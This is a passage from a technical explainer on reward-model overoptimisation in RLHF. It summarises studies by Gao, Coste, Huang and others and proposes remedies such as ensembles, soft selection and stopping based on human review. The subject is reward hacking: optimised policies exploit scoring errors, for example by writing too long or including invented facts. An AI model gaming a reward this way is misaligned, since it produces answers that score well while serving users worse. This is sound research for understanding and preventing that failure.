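Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one scoring function, using different KL weights, and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people's preference for them fell further and further below what the function predicted, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries with lower scores.

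Charting the whole curve this way takes many human judgments, because each point needs its own set of comparisons and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the human judges with a model, the six-billion-parameter scoring function from the InstructGPT project. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers fitted proxy functions with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO without a KL penalty in others, and recorded the gold score throughout.

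One of their examples uses the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a definition of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold model rated the pothole answer above the sponge, which few people would. Its scores are consistent and so good for measuring curves, but they aren't a substitute for human opinion.

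### The shape of the curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Averaged over many questions, and with the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficients a and b are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

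The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to existing data. The PPO formula cannot be right at d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Versions without this flaw either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

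For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. Setting it to zero gives a peak at

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{a^2}{4b^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For PPO, the slope is a − b ln d − b, so the peak is at

$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(a/b - 1)}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

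If a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, values chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving ln n − (n−1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

| n | KL (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Best-of-16 gets 90 per cent of the largest possible gain with about a ninth of the samples that the peak requires, so a developer who is unsure where it lies loses little by choosing a smaller n.

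The PPO peak is much harder to calculate in advance because it depends exponentially on a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, it comes at 20 nats, but if b is really 0.36, it comes at 35. The same 10 per cent error in b would move the best-of-n peak only from 4 to 4.9 nats. A developer can use the PPO formula to describe a finished run, but shouldn't rely on it to decide when to stop one.

### What moved the peak

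Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. As the number of parameters grew, the best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of that number, and *b* fell. For PPO, *a* could be held constant across proxy sizes, and only *b* changed.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than random guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

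The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a six-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. These results come from only two policy sizes.

For a given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it but, surprisingly, no higher gold scores. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so it affected quality much as ending the run early would. If this holds generally, developers can use a KL penalty or early stopping, whichever is more convenient. However, Gao and colleagues saw some evidence that the result is particularly sensitive to the training settings. They mostly used default settings, and they could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update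 seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

In these experiments the proxy was trained to imitate another neural network, whose labels were perfectly consistent. The setup leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want, which is the whole problem in the running example. The measured curves therefore show how a proxy departs from its labels, and overoptimisation relative to what people want can start earlier.

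### How the budget depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Under their rule, the achievable gain in quality grows as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

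In their model, the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it starts from a policy that chooses answers independently of their quality, so their quality is average. By a standard inequality, moving K nats away from this policy can raise average quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

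The data limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so its expected quality is the average. A policy can do no better than pick the best answer it has information about, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Adding one to 2pM covers the case in which no compared answer is better than average.

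They also show that a policy can come close to this limit. If the dataset compares every pair among √(2M) answers, the gain has the same form, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1+2pM). For M = 60,000 comparisons, √(2M) is about 346 answers.

If M is 60,000 and p is 1 per cent, the useful budget is at most ln 1,201, or 7.1 nats. Doubling the comparisons adds 0.7 nats to the budget and about 5 per cent to the largest possible gain. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, so a budget that grows with ln M allows n to grow in proportion to M. The budget proved achievable allows n to grow in proportion to √M. A developer who found the best n to be 64 with 10,000 comparisons might therefore look for it between 128 and 256 after collecting 40,000.

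This is only a guide to where to look, because nobody can measure p and the model leaves out much of what a scoring function does. Taken literally, the model implies that comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas real scoring functions generalise to new answers. It also predicts that quality levels off once optimisation passes the budget, because its scoring function gives each answer exactly the quality one should expect from the data. Real functions make worse errors, so optimising past the budget can reduce quality.

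To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter scoring function as the gold judge and fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n. They then repeated this by exponentially reweighting the same answers, which approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training. For the smallest proxies with best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

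These results are strong evidence that returns to extra comparisons diminish sharply, but the exact form is less certain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and when random noise reversed a third of the labels, the share of variance explained fell to about 95 per cent. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the results do not separate the value of more prompts from that of more comparisons, and the smallest dataset had only two prompts. They also fitted the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so the advice on setting the budget rests mainly on the theory. The experiment involved no human judges and no trained policies.

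### Why quality falls

Ordinary noise in the scores explains why quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Gao and colleagues show that an answer whose score is s points above average is then expected to be

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

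points better than average. If the errors have a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of any gain in score is real. However hard the developer optimises, a higher score still means a better answer on average. Because their curves do turn down, something else must be at work.

One possibility is that a few errors are very large. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and F scores 99 per cent of answers correctly but overrates the other 1 per cent, chosen at random, by 10 points. With n = 16, the batch usually contains no overrated answer, and the selected answer is on average 1.51 points better than a random one. With n = 200, the batch contains at least one overrated answer 87 per cent of the time, and the average gain falls to 0.83. A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but not negligibly so. If quality is normally distributed and the errors are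 independent of it and have a heavy enough tail, a larger search keeps finding larger errors, and the gain eventually shrinks towards zero. Gao and colleagues mentioned that unusual error distributions could explain their curves but did not test for them.

Optimising too hard probably fails mainly because the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the labellers compared. For example, the longer answers in those comparisons may always have been better. Optimisation can then push the policy towards lengths that no labeller judged, where extra length no longer improves the answer but the scoring function still rewards it. OpenAI saw this in related experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

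A feature can also correlate with quality without causing it. If well-informed writers tend to write more, length predicts quality in the training data, but making an answer longer does not make it better informed. These problems persist in methods that don't need a scoring function. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods.

### Using several scoring functions

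If F overrates an answer because of an accident of its training, a second function trained slightly differently may not overrate it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five functions on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean.

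Suppose four of the five functions score C at 2 and one scores it at −1, while all five score B at 1. C's mean is 1.4, so the mean still selects C. Its lowest score is −1, so the lowest-score rule selects B. C's variance is 1.44, and subtracting half of it from the mean leaves 0.68, so that rule also selects B.

Coste and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter function trained on human preferences to assign gold scores, and much smaller functions as proxies. To imitate disagreement between people, they also ran the experiments with a quarter of the labels wrong. In best-of-n up to n = 12,500, they saw no overoptimisation when they ranked answers by the lowest score in an ensemble of proxies, or by the mean score minus a penalty for variance. Ranking by the mean alone prevented overoptimisation with clean labels but not with noisy ones. Compared with a single proxy, ensembles raised the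 final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

These percentages overstate what a careful developer would gain. They compare results at the end of a fixed search, when the results from a single scoring function may be well past their peak. A developer who had chosen a good n for the single function would have started from a better result.

With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without visibly lowering quality. A single scoring function trained on noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered quality considerably.

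Ensembles detect only errors on which their members disagree. Five functions trained on labels that favour an invented fact will all favour it, so even the lowest of their scores will be too high. Functions that start from the same pretrained model probably share other errors too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of scoring errors. An ensemble is still worth trying for best-of-n, since it only requires fitting F a few more times and scoring each answer with every copy.

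### Selecting less greedily

Another remedy is to not always take the top-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n draws n answers, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λF), where F is the answer's score. When λ is 0, every answer has the same chance. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

Aminian and colleagues prove that if scores lie between 0 and R_max, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n is at most

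$$\ln\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\lambda R_{\max}}}$$

As n grows, this bound approaches λR_max, so λ limits how far selection can go however large n is. In the running example with λ = 1 and a very large n, the method gives the same distribution as the ideal trained policy at β = 1. Its true quality is 0.04, which is far better than the −1 of ordinary best-of-n but still lower than with no selection.

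When the scoring function is accurate, their analysis favours ordinary best-of-n, because softening only makes the best response less likely to be chosen. When it isn't, some intermediate λ gives a better guarantee. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter model with one strong scoring function and one weak one, using a language model as the judge. With the weak function, quality fell at large n, and softening reduced the fall. The test was small, and the theory compares upper limits on the loss, so the method with the better guarantee may not have the lower actual loss. Soft selection also depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer who refits F has to choose λ again.

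Audrey Huang, Adam Block and colleagues (2025) made a stronger criticism of best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They assumed that the scoring function has a small mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and asked what average true quality each method can guarantee. They found that ordinary best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best choice of n, except when answers are simply right or wrong, in which case it is optimal with the right n.

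Their alternative penalises the policy by its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which is the average under the reference policy of the squared difference between the probability ratio π/π_ref and 1. With a penalty weight of γ, the best policy gives each answer a probability ratio of

$$\max\left(0,\ 1 + \frac{F(x,y) - \mu}{2\gamma}\right)$$

where μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas a KL penalty lets it rise exponentially, so an answer with an extreme score gains much less. The result also does not get worse as the number of samples grows. In the running example, true quality stays at exactly 0.20 for any γ of 0.25 or more and falls below that for smaller values. The penalty prevents harm there without producing any benefit.

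Sriraman and Block answered this criticism in 2026 (Block is an author of both papers). They point out that in the earlier experiments, best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly beat the penalised method on either quality or the number of samples needed. They explain this by measuring success by win rate, the usual way to compare language models, instead of average quality. A rare answer of enormous value can change a policy's average quality a lot while hardly changing its win rate.

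Let ε be the share of pairs drawn from the reference policy that F puts in the wrong order. Since best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely, it can multiply the effect of these errors by at most n. Up to a constant, its win rate falls short of that of any chosen target policy by at most

$$n\,\varepsilon \ln(1/\varepsilon) + E$$

Here E is the part of the target policy's probability that lies above n/ln(1/ε) times the reference probability. A larger n reduces E because the search finds more of the rare answers the target policy gives, but it also increases the first term. They prove that no method that samples from the reference policy and scores the samples can guarantee a much better result. With the right n, best-of-n is therefore optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

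In the running example, F misorders C against both A and B, so ε is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18. By n = 6, even nε is greater than 1, so a guarantee about a win rate is vacuous.

Sriraman and Block also propose a simple variant that does not get worse as the number of samples increases. The system draws N answers, keeps the top one in m by score, and returns one of those at random. In the running example, with a very large N, the results are as follows:

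| Answers kept | Chance of returning A, B, C | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| top half | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40 |
| top 40% | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 |
| top quarter | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| top tenth | 0, 0, 1 | −1.00 |

The best ordinary setting, n = 2, gives a quality of 0.26, and keeping the top 40 per cent gives almost twice that. It removes every A, and choosing at random among the rest returns B three times in four. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling F doesn't affect it. But keeping the top tenth returns only C, so the developer still has to choose m well. Sriraman and Block concede this and expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice. They also prove that the chi-squared method can do much worse than theirs on win rate, but they report no experiments.

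The ensemble has the best experimental support of these remedies. The top-fraction rule takes almost no extra work to try on answers that a developer has already sampled and scored. Every remedy has a setting that controls how strongly the system optimises, even if it is only n or the number of training steps, and a developer needs a judge other than F to find the best value.

### Stopping on fresh human judgments

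None of these works gives a complete stopping rule for human judges, but their results suggest a procedure, which could work as follows for best-of-n.

1. Set aside about 500 prompts that resemble real use and that played no part in fitting F. Draw 64 answers to each from the reference policy and score them all.
2. Decide in advance which values of n to test, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64. For each prompt, take the best of the first 4 answers, the best of the first 16, and so on.
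3. Ask reviewers to compare the answer selected at each n with the one selected at the previous n, without telling them which is which. Best-of-16 and best-of-64 return the same answer for a quarter of the prompts, which need no review and count as ties.
4. Move to the larger n only if reviewers clearly prefer it. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so a win rate of 54 per cent is a reasonable threshold.
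5. Measure the chosen setting's win rate again on new prompts, because the setting that looked best in the first test probably benefited from some luck.

The whole test takes about 1,100 comparisons, less than 2 per cent of the number that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training. It is deliberately cautious. In the running example, reviewers like best-of-4 no more than a single answer, so the developer would keep n = 1 and miss the small improvement at n = 2. Detecting that improvement, a 51 per cent win rate, would take many thousands of comparisons, whereas a hundred would make the damage at n = 16 obvious, since the win rate there is 33 per cent.

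The reviewers need more time and better information than the original labellers had. If they judge as quickly as the people who missed the invented fact in C, they will approve of C again, and the largest n will look best in the test. For factual questions, they should check claims against sources. A separate scoring function can rule out bad settings with little effort before the human test, but if it was trained on the same labellers' judgements, its scores will reflect the same mistakes.

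For PPO, the developer saves checkpoints during training and has reviewers compare them in the same way. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so checkpoints saved at equal intervals will be spread evenly along the curve. Comparing the reviewers' preferences with those F predicts also helps. If the predicted win rate keeps rising from one checkpoint to the next while the actual one stays flat or falls, further training against F is pointless.

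The developer can then collect new comparisons on answers from the best checkpoint, refit F and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run of total distance d into k such stages adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single run that stops at its peak gains 1.79, and four stages covering the same distance would gain 4.28. This estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, is optimistic because it assumes that every refitted function is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up exactly. Each refitted function has its own peak, so each stage needs a fresh round of judgments. The developer should stop when a new stage no longer produces answers that reviewers prefer.

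## Choosing between best-of-n and PPO

A developer who knows roughly how hard to optimise a scoring function still has to choose between best-of-n selection and PPO fine-tuning. Experiments that tried both methods differ on which works better, largely because the researchers held different things equal when comparing them.

### Experiments with both methods

Stiennon and colleagues ran best-of-n on samples from their 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, with n up to 2,048, and trained PPO policies with a range of KL weights. Raising n or lowering the KL weight raised the average score, so they could compare best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average score. Labellers found them similar in quality, although the PPO policy was farther from the supervised model in KL divergence. Best-of-2,048 has a divergence of at most 6.6 nats, while the most heavily optimised PPO policy whose summaries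 the researchers printed had reached about 250. They mention the comparison only briefly, in an appendix, and give no numbers, so we can't tell how close the policies were in quality.

Gao and colleagues compared the two methods more carefully, but with their gold scoring model as the judge instead of people. When they plotted the gold score against KL divergence, PPO improved more slowly than best-of-n and also started to decline much later. The two curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Best-of-n was slightly ahead at low proxy scores, but PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Gao and colleagues do not explain the higher peak. One possibility is that PPO can learn answers that the starting policy almost never gives, whereas best-of-n can select them only if they happen to be sampled. The size of PPO's lead may also depend on the training settings, which were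 mostly defaults.

Best-of-n did better than PPO in WebGPT's human evaluations (Nakano et al.). Best-of-64 answers won 68 per cent of comparisons with answers from a model trained only on demonstrations, while the PPO model's answers won 58 per cent. If these preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61 per cent of the time.

But best-of-64 used 64 times as much computation per question, and the researchers found PPO useful when that computation was limited. They also suggest other reasons for the result. Browsing the web 64 times lets the system visit many more sites and use the results to assess which visits were worthwhile. Most of the comparisons used to fit F came from the demonstration model and from best-of-n, so F may have been more reliable on the answers that best-of-n produces. PPO also has settings to tune, while best-of-n has hardly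 any. Tuning the demonstration model's training length and sampling temperature removed much of PPO's original lead over it.

Human comparisons are expensive, and *AlpacaFarm* (2023) offers a way to run such experiments with language models as judges. Against a common opponent, its PPO model won 55.1 per cent of human judgments, and a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples won 44.3 per cent. With simulated judges, the win rates were 46.8 and 36.7 per cent, almost the same gap. Across all the methods tested, the human and simulated rankings had a 0.98 correlation. However, the simulated judges put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, while people put it 2.2 points behind. Simulated judges can therefore be good enough to establish that PPO beats fine-tuning on examples, but they may not be reliable enough to choose between PPO and best-of-n when the two perform similarly.

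The largest recent ranking of RLHF algorithms compares ways to train a policy and doesn't test selecting answers at the time of use, so it is less relevant to this choice than it looks. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested seventeen algorithms on Reddit summaries and on conversations, using models with two billion parameters. Every algorithm had the same budget for trying out settings, and the project took more than 3,500 training runs. The top performers included "Best of N", DPO, a related method called IPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline, but not PPO. "Best of N" here is a training method in which the system samples a few answers, picks the best, and trains the model to imitate it, so that afterwards the model answers each query with a single sample. It worked best with N of 2 or 4.

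Its judge was also weak. A seven-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each algorithm's answers with the starting model's on 200 prompts, and the researchers estimated its accuracy at 70 per cent. If it erred equally often in both directions, a true ten-point lead would appear as a four-point lead. The standard error of each win rate is about 3.5 points, so the experiment could not reliably rank the top algorithms.

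### What to hold equal

Gao and colleagues advise against comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence, even though both start from the same reference policy. A policy can move far from the reference without its answers getting any better or worse. Suppose the reference policy opens one answer in ten with "Sure", and training happens to make it do so every time. This adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the divergence, about as much as best-of-26, yet it may not affect F's score or matter to the reader. A well-aimed change can also alter a model's behaviour a great deal at a low divergence.

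Divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, whereas in PPO without a penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and some of it is unrelated to the score.

Gui and colleagues also point out that divergence is harder to measure for a trained policy than for best-of-n. A formula gives an upper bound for best-of-n, but for a trained policy the divergence has to be estimated from samples, which is hard when there are so many possible answers. A training algorithm that optimises against the estimate can also exploit its errors and produce a policy that has moved further than the logged estimate indicates.

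Three other quantities are better bases for comparison, each for a different purpose. Holding the average score from F equal, as Stiennon and colleagues did, shows whether one method exploits errors in F more than the other. To do this, a developer can score 64 reference answers to each prompt and use the subset formula given earlier to find the n whose average score matches the PPO policy's. Reviewers then compare the two sets of answers. This only works if both methods used the same F and the PPO policy's average score is within the range that best-of-n can reach with 64 answers.

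For a developer who wants good answers at a low price, it makes more sense to compare how much computation each method needs to reach the same human win rate. The judge should be human, or at least independent of F. Nakano and colleagues relied on their second scoring function only where they had not trained with PPO. A second function good enough for choosing n may therefore be misleading when comparing best-of-n with a PPO checkpoint.

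The third option is to fix the total computation and compare quality. The total has to include both training and queries, because PPO does most of its computation during training and best-of-n does all of it when answering queries. Counting only the computation per query will favour PPO, while leaving out that computation will favour best-of-n with a large n.

### When the two methods produce the same distribution

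In theory, the two methods can be almost the same thing. With u again standing for an answer's rank from 0 to 1, best-of-n and the ideal KL-penalised policy multiply its reference probability by these factors:

$$\frac{\pi_n(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = n\,u^{n-1}, \qquad \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{F(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Best-of-n weights each answer by its rank alone, while the ideal policy weights it by its score. The two weights are equal for every answer if F = b + (n−1)β ln u for some constant b. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only case in which the distributions match exactly, provided that the scores are continuous and two answers never tie. In this case, the scores have a maximum, b, and fall short of it by amounts that follow an exponential distribution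 with a mean of (n−1)β. If the mean shortfall is 3 points, best-of-4 is identical to the ideal policy at β = 1, and best-of-16 is identical to the ideal policy at β = 0.2.

Real models have a finite number of answers, so an exact match is not to be expected. But the mismatch can be tiny. With d equally likely answers and scores of the same form, the KL divergence between the two distributions is close to

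$$\frac{n}{8(n-2)\,d^2}$$

for n of at least 4. With n = 10 and 100 answers, this is about 0.000016 nats.

The gap between best-of-n and the ideal policy is larger when scores have a different distribution. If they are normally distributed, the ideal policy shifts the mean and keeps the same spread, and at a divergence of K nats it gains √(2K) standard deviations. The table compares this gain with that of best-of-n at the same divergence.

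| n | KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n, in standard deviations | Gain from the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

The ideal policy gains about 10 per cent more than best-of-n at n = 4 and 6 per cent more at n = 1,000, and the advantage keeps shrinking as n grows.

The two methods also reach about the same score on long answers, even when the scores are not normal. Suppose an answer has m tokens, the KL-constrained policy has a limit of δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and best-of-n gets n = e^(mδ) draws. The probability that the average score per token reaches a high level s falls exponentially with length, roughly as e^(−mJ(s)), where J(s) measures how unusual that level is. With e^(mδ) draws, the best answer reaches about the level at which J(s) = δ. The smallest KL divergence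 that lets a policy average s is J(s) nats per token, so the constrained policy reaches about the same level. Earlier work had proved this for tokens drawn independently. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and show that the divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

The proof does not justify using the methods interchangeably. Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume that an answer's score is a sum of local scores, one for each short stretch of text. A penalty for repetition may have this form, but F scores a whole answer at once, and one false sentence can spoil an otherwise good page. The divergence per token can also vanish while the total keeps growing. If the total grew as √m, for example, it would be 30 nats for a 900-token answer. The required n is also impractical. With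 200 tokens and 0.1 nats per token, n would have to be e²⁰, or about 485 million, yet an ordinary PPO run can reach the same 20 nats. Finally, the theorem compares two ideal distributions, and PPO only approximates its target distribution.

### The best win rate for a given divergence

The ideal policy above maximises the average score. Gui and colleagues instead looked for the policy with the highest win rate over the reference policy at a given KL divergence. An answer's rank u is the chance that it beats a random reference answer, so the win rate is the average of u over the policy's answers. Maximising the win rate with a KL penalty is the usual RLHF problem with ranks in place of scores. The solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a factor proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c allows more divergence.

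Best-of-n weights each response by nuⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower. This curve is similar in shape to the exponential weighting used by the best possible policy with the same KL divergence from the base model. At n = 2, the best possible policy beats the base model 67.6 per cent of the time and best-of-2 beats it 66.7 per cent of the time. At n = 4 the figures are 80.4 and 80.0 per cent, and at n = 16 both round to 94.1 per cent.

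Like the earlier formulas for best-of-n's win rate and divergence, the result assumes that ties never occur and that F determines which response wins. It also uses KL divergence to measure how far a policy has moved from the original model, despite the problems described above. It does not prove that best-of-n is better than training, because a developer could replace the scores with ranks before running PPO, and training would then aim directly at the optimal policy.

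In the running example, the ideal policy with 1/β = 1.3 has a higher mean score than best-of-4 and a lower divergence, because no policy with the same divergence as the ideal policy has a higher mean score. Raising 1/β to 1.324 makes its divergence equal to that of best-of-4.

| | Best-of-4 | Ideal policy, 1/β = 1.3 | Ideal policy, 1/β = 1.324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.522 |
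| Mean score | 1.214 | 1.245 | 1.259 |
| Win rate judged by F | 76.0% | 75.0% | 75.4% |
| Win rate with people, as F predicts | 64.9% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

Best-of-4 has the higher win rate when F is the judge, and the most any policy could achieve at this divergence is 76.1 per cent. It gives B more often and both A and C less often. This helps the win rate, because B already beats A, the most common reference answer, but is less good for the mean score, because C scores one point more than B. When people are the judges and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the size of the score gap matters again and the ideal policy is slightly ahead. All these differences are too small to be a good basis for choosing a method, and errors in F, imperfect training and the amount of computation needed matter far more.

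### Whether a better scoring function helps both methods

Before paying for a better scoring function, a developer would want to know which method it will improve. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained four scoring functions, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback alone or a mixture of UltraFeedback and several other datasets. They used each function to select from the same 16 answers per prompt, written by Tülu 2 13B, a supervised model, and then to train that model with PPO. They evaluated the results mostly on benchmarks with known answers or automatic checks. Before PPO training, the model averaged 56.8 across all eleven tests and solved 46 per cent of the school mathematics problems.

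| Scoring function | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | School mathematics after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mixture | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mixture | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5% |

Replacing the small UltraFeedback scoring function with the large one added 4.5 points to the gain from best-of-n selection but only 0.6 points to the average after PPO. The scoring function that ranked second for best-of-n ranked third for PPO.

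The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Ivison and colleagues tested best-of-16 only on tasks that require a long written answer, while the PPO average includes tests of abilities that preference training hardly changes, such as factual knowledge. But none of the six categories in that average rose by more than 1.9 points with the larger function, so the mix of tests cannot explain the whole difference. The researchers trained with each function on the same prompts but give no error margins, so a gap of 0.6 points may be partly noise.

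PPO benefited from the larger functions in one setting. When the training prompts came from the training set of the same mathematics benchmark, the best model trained with a 70-billion-parameter function solved 62 per cent of the problems, 16 percentage points more than the starting model. With the small UltraFeedback function, prompts from outside UltraFeedback made the results worse, probably because the function was inaccurate on unfamiliar questions. The benefit of a better function in PPO therefore depends on training prompts that produce responses worth scoring. Best-of-n selection avoids this dependence because the function scores responses to the users' own prompts.

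Later work found similar results. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that larger scoring functions improved the trained policy, but much less than they improved best-of-n. The RewardBench 2 experiments described earlier also fit this pattern, and Razin and colleagues' work on reward variance may help explain it. None of these experiments tested whether a much longer or better-tuned PPO run would benefit as much as best-of-n does.

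A developer choosing between a larger scoring function and more computation for training should therefore prioritize the larger function when using best-of-n. For PPO, Ivison and colleagues note that a 13-billion-parameter function does almost as well when computation is limited. They also found that the larger UltraFeedback function worked well with lower KL weights, so it may be worth using for a more stable run even if the final averages are close.

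### Variety and unfamiliar prompts

Training also changes how varied the answers are and how well they suit new subjects. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that PPO did better than supervised fine-tuning on prompts unlike those in training, but gave less varied answers.

An experiment by Stiennon and colleagues supports the first point. They had people rate summaries of news articles, written by models trained only on Reddit posts, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model averaged 5.25, and the supervised model of the same size averaged 4.41. A supervised model trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and its summaries were about 70 per cent longer.

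These results compare PPO with imitation, so they do not by themselves favour PPO over best-of-n. Best-of-n can also generalise to new subjects if F does, as F did for news summaries in the same project. Errors appear at different stages, because best-of-n needs F to score responses to every unfamiliar prompt that users send, while PPO uses F only on the training prompts and then relies on the policy to generalise from them.

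Preserving variety is a clearer reason to prefer best-of-n. If the reference policy is uniform over its possible answers and has an entropy of 50 nats, any new policy's entropy is 50 nats minus its KL divergence from the reference. Best-of-64 leaves 46.8 nats, while a policy trained to a divergence of 20 nats leaves 30. Real policies are not uniform, so the relation is only approximate for them, but best-of-n at any practical n can remove only a few nats. Nakano and colleagues listed lower entropy as one drawback of PPO, and Spangher and colleagues saw some trained models repeat identical outputs while their scores stayed high. Variety matters for a tool that suggests story ideas or product names, where users ask again because they want something different. It matters less for summaries, since users usually want only one.

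### When training becomes cheaper

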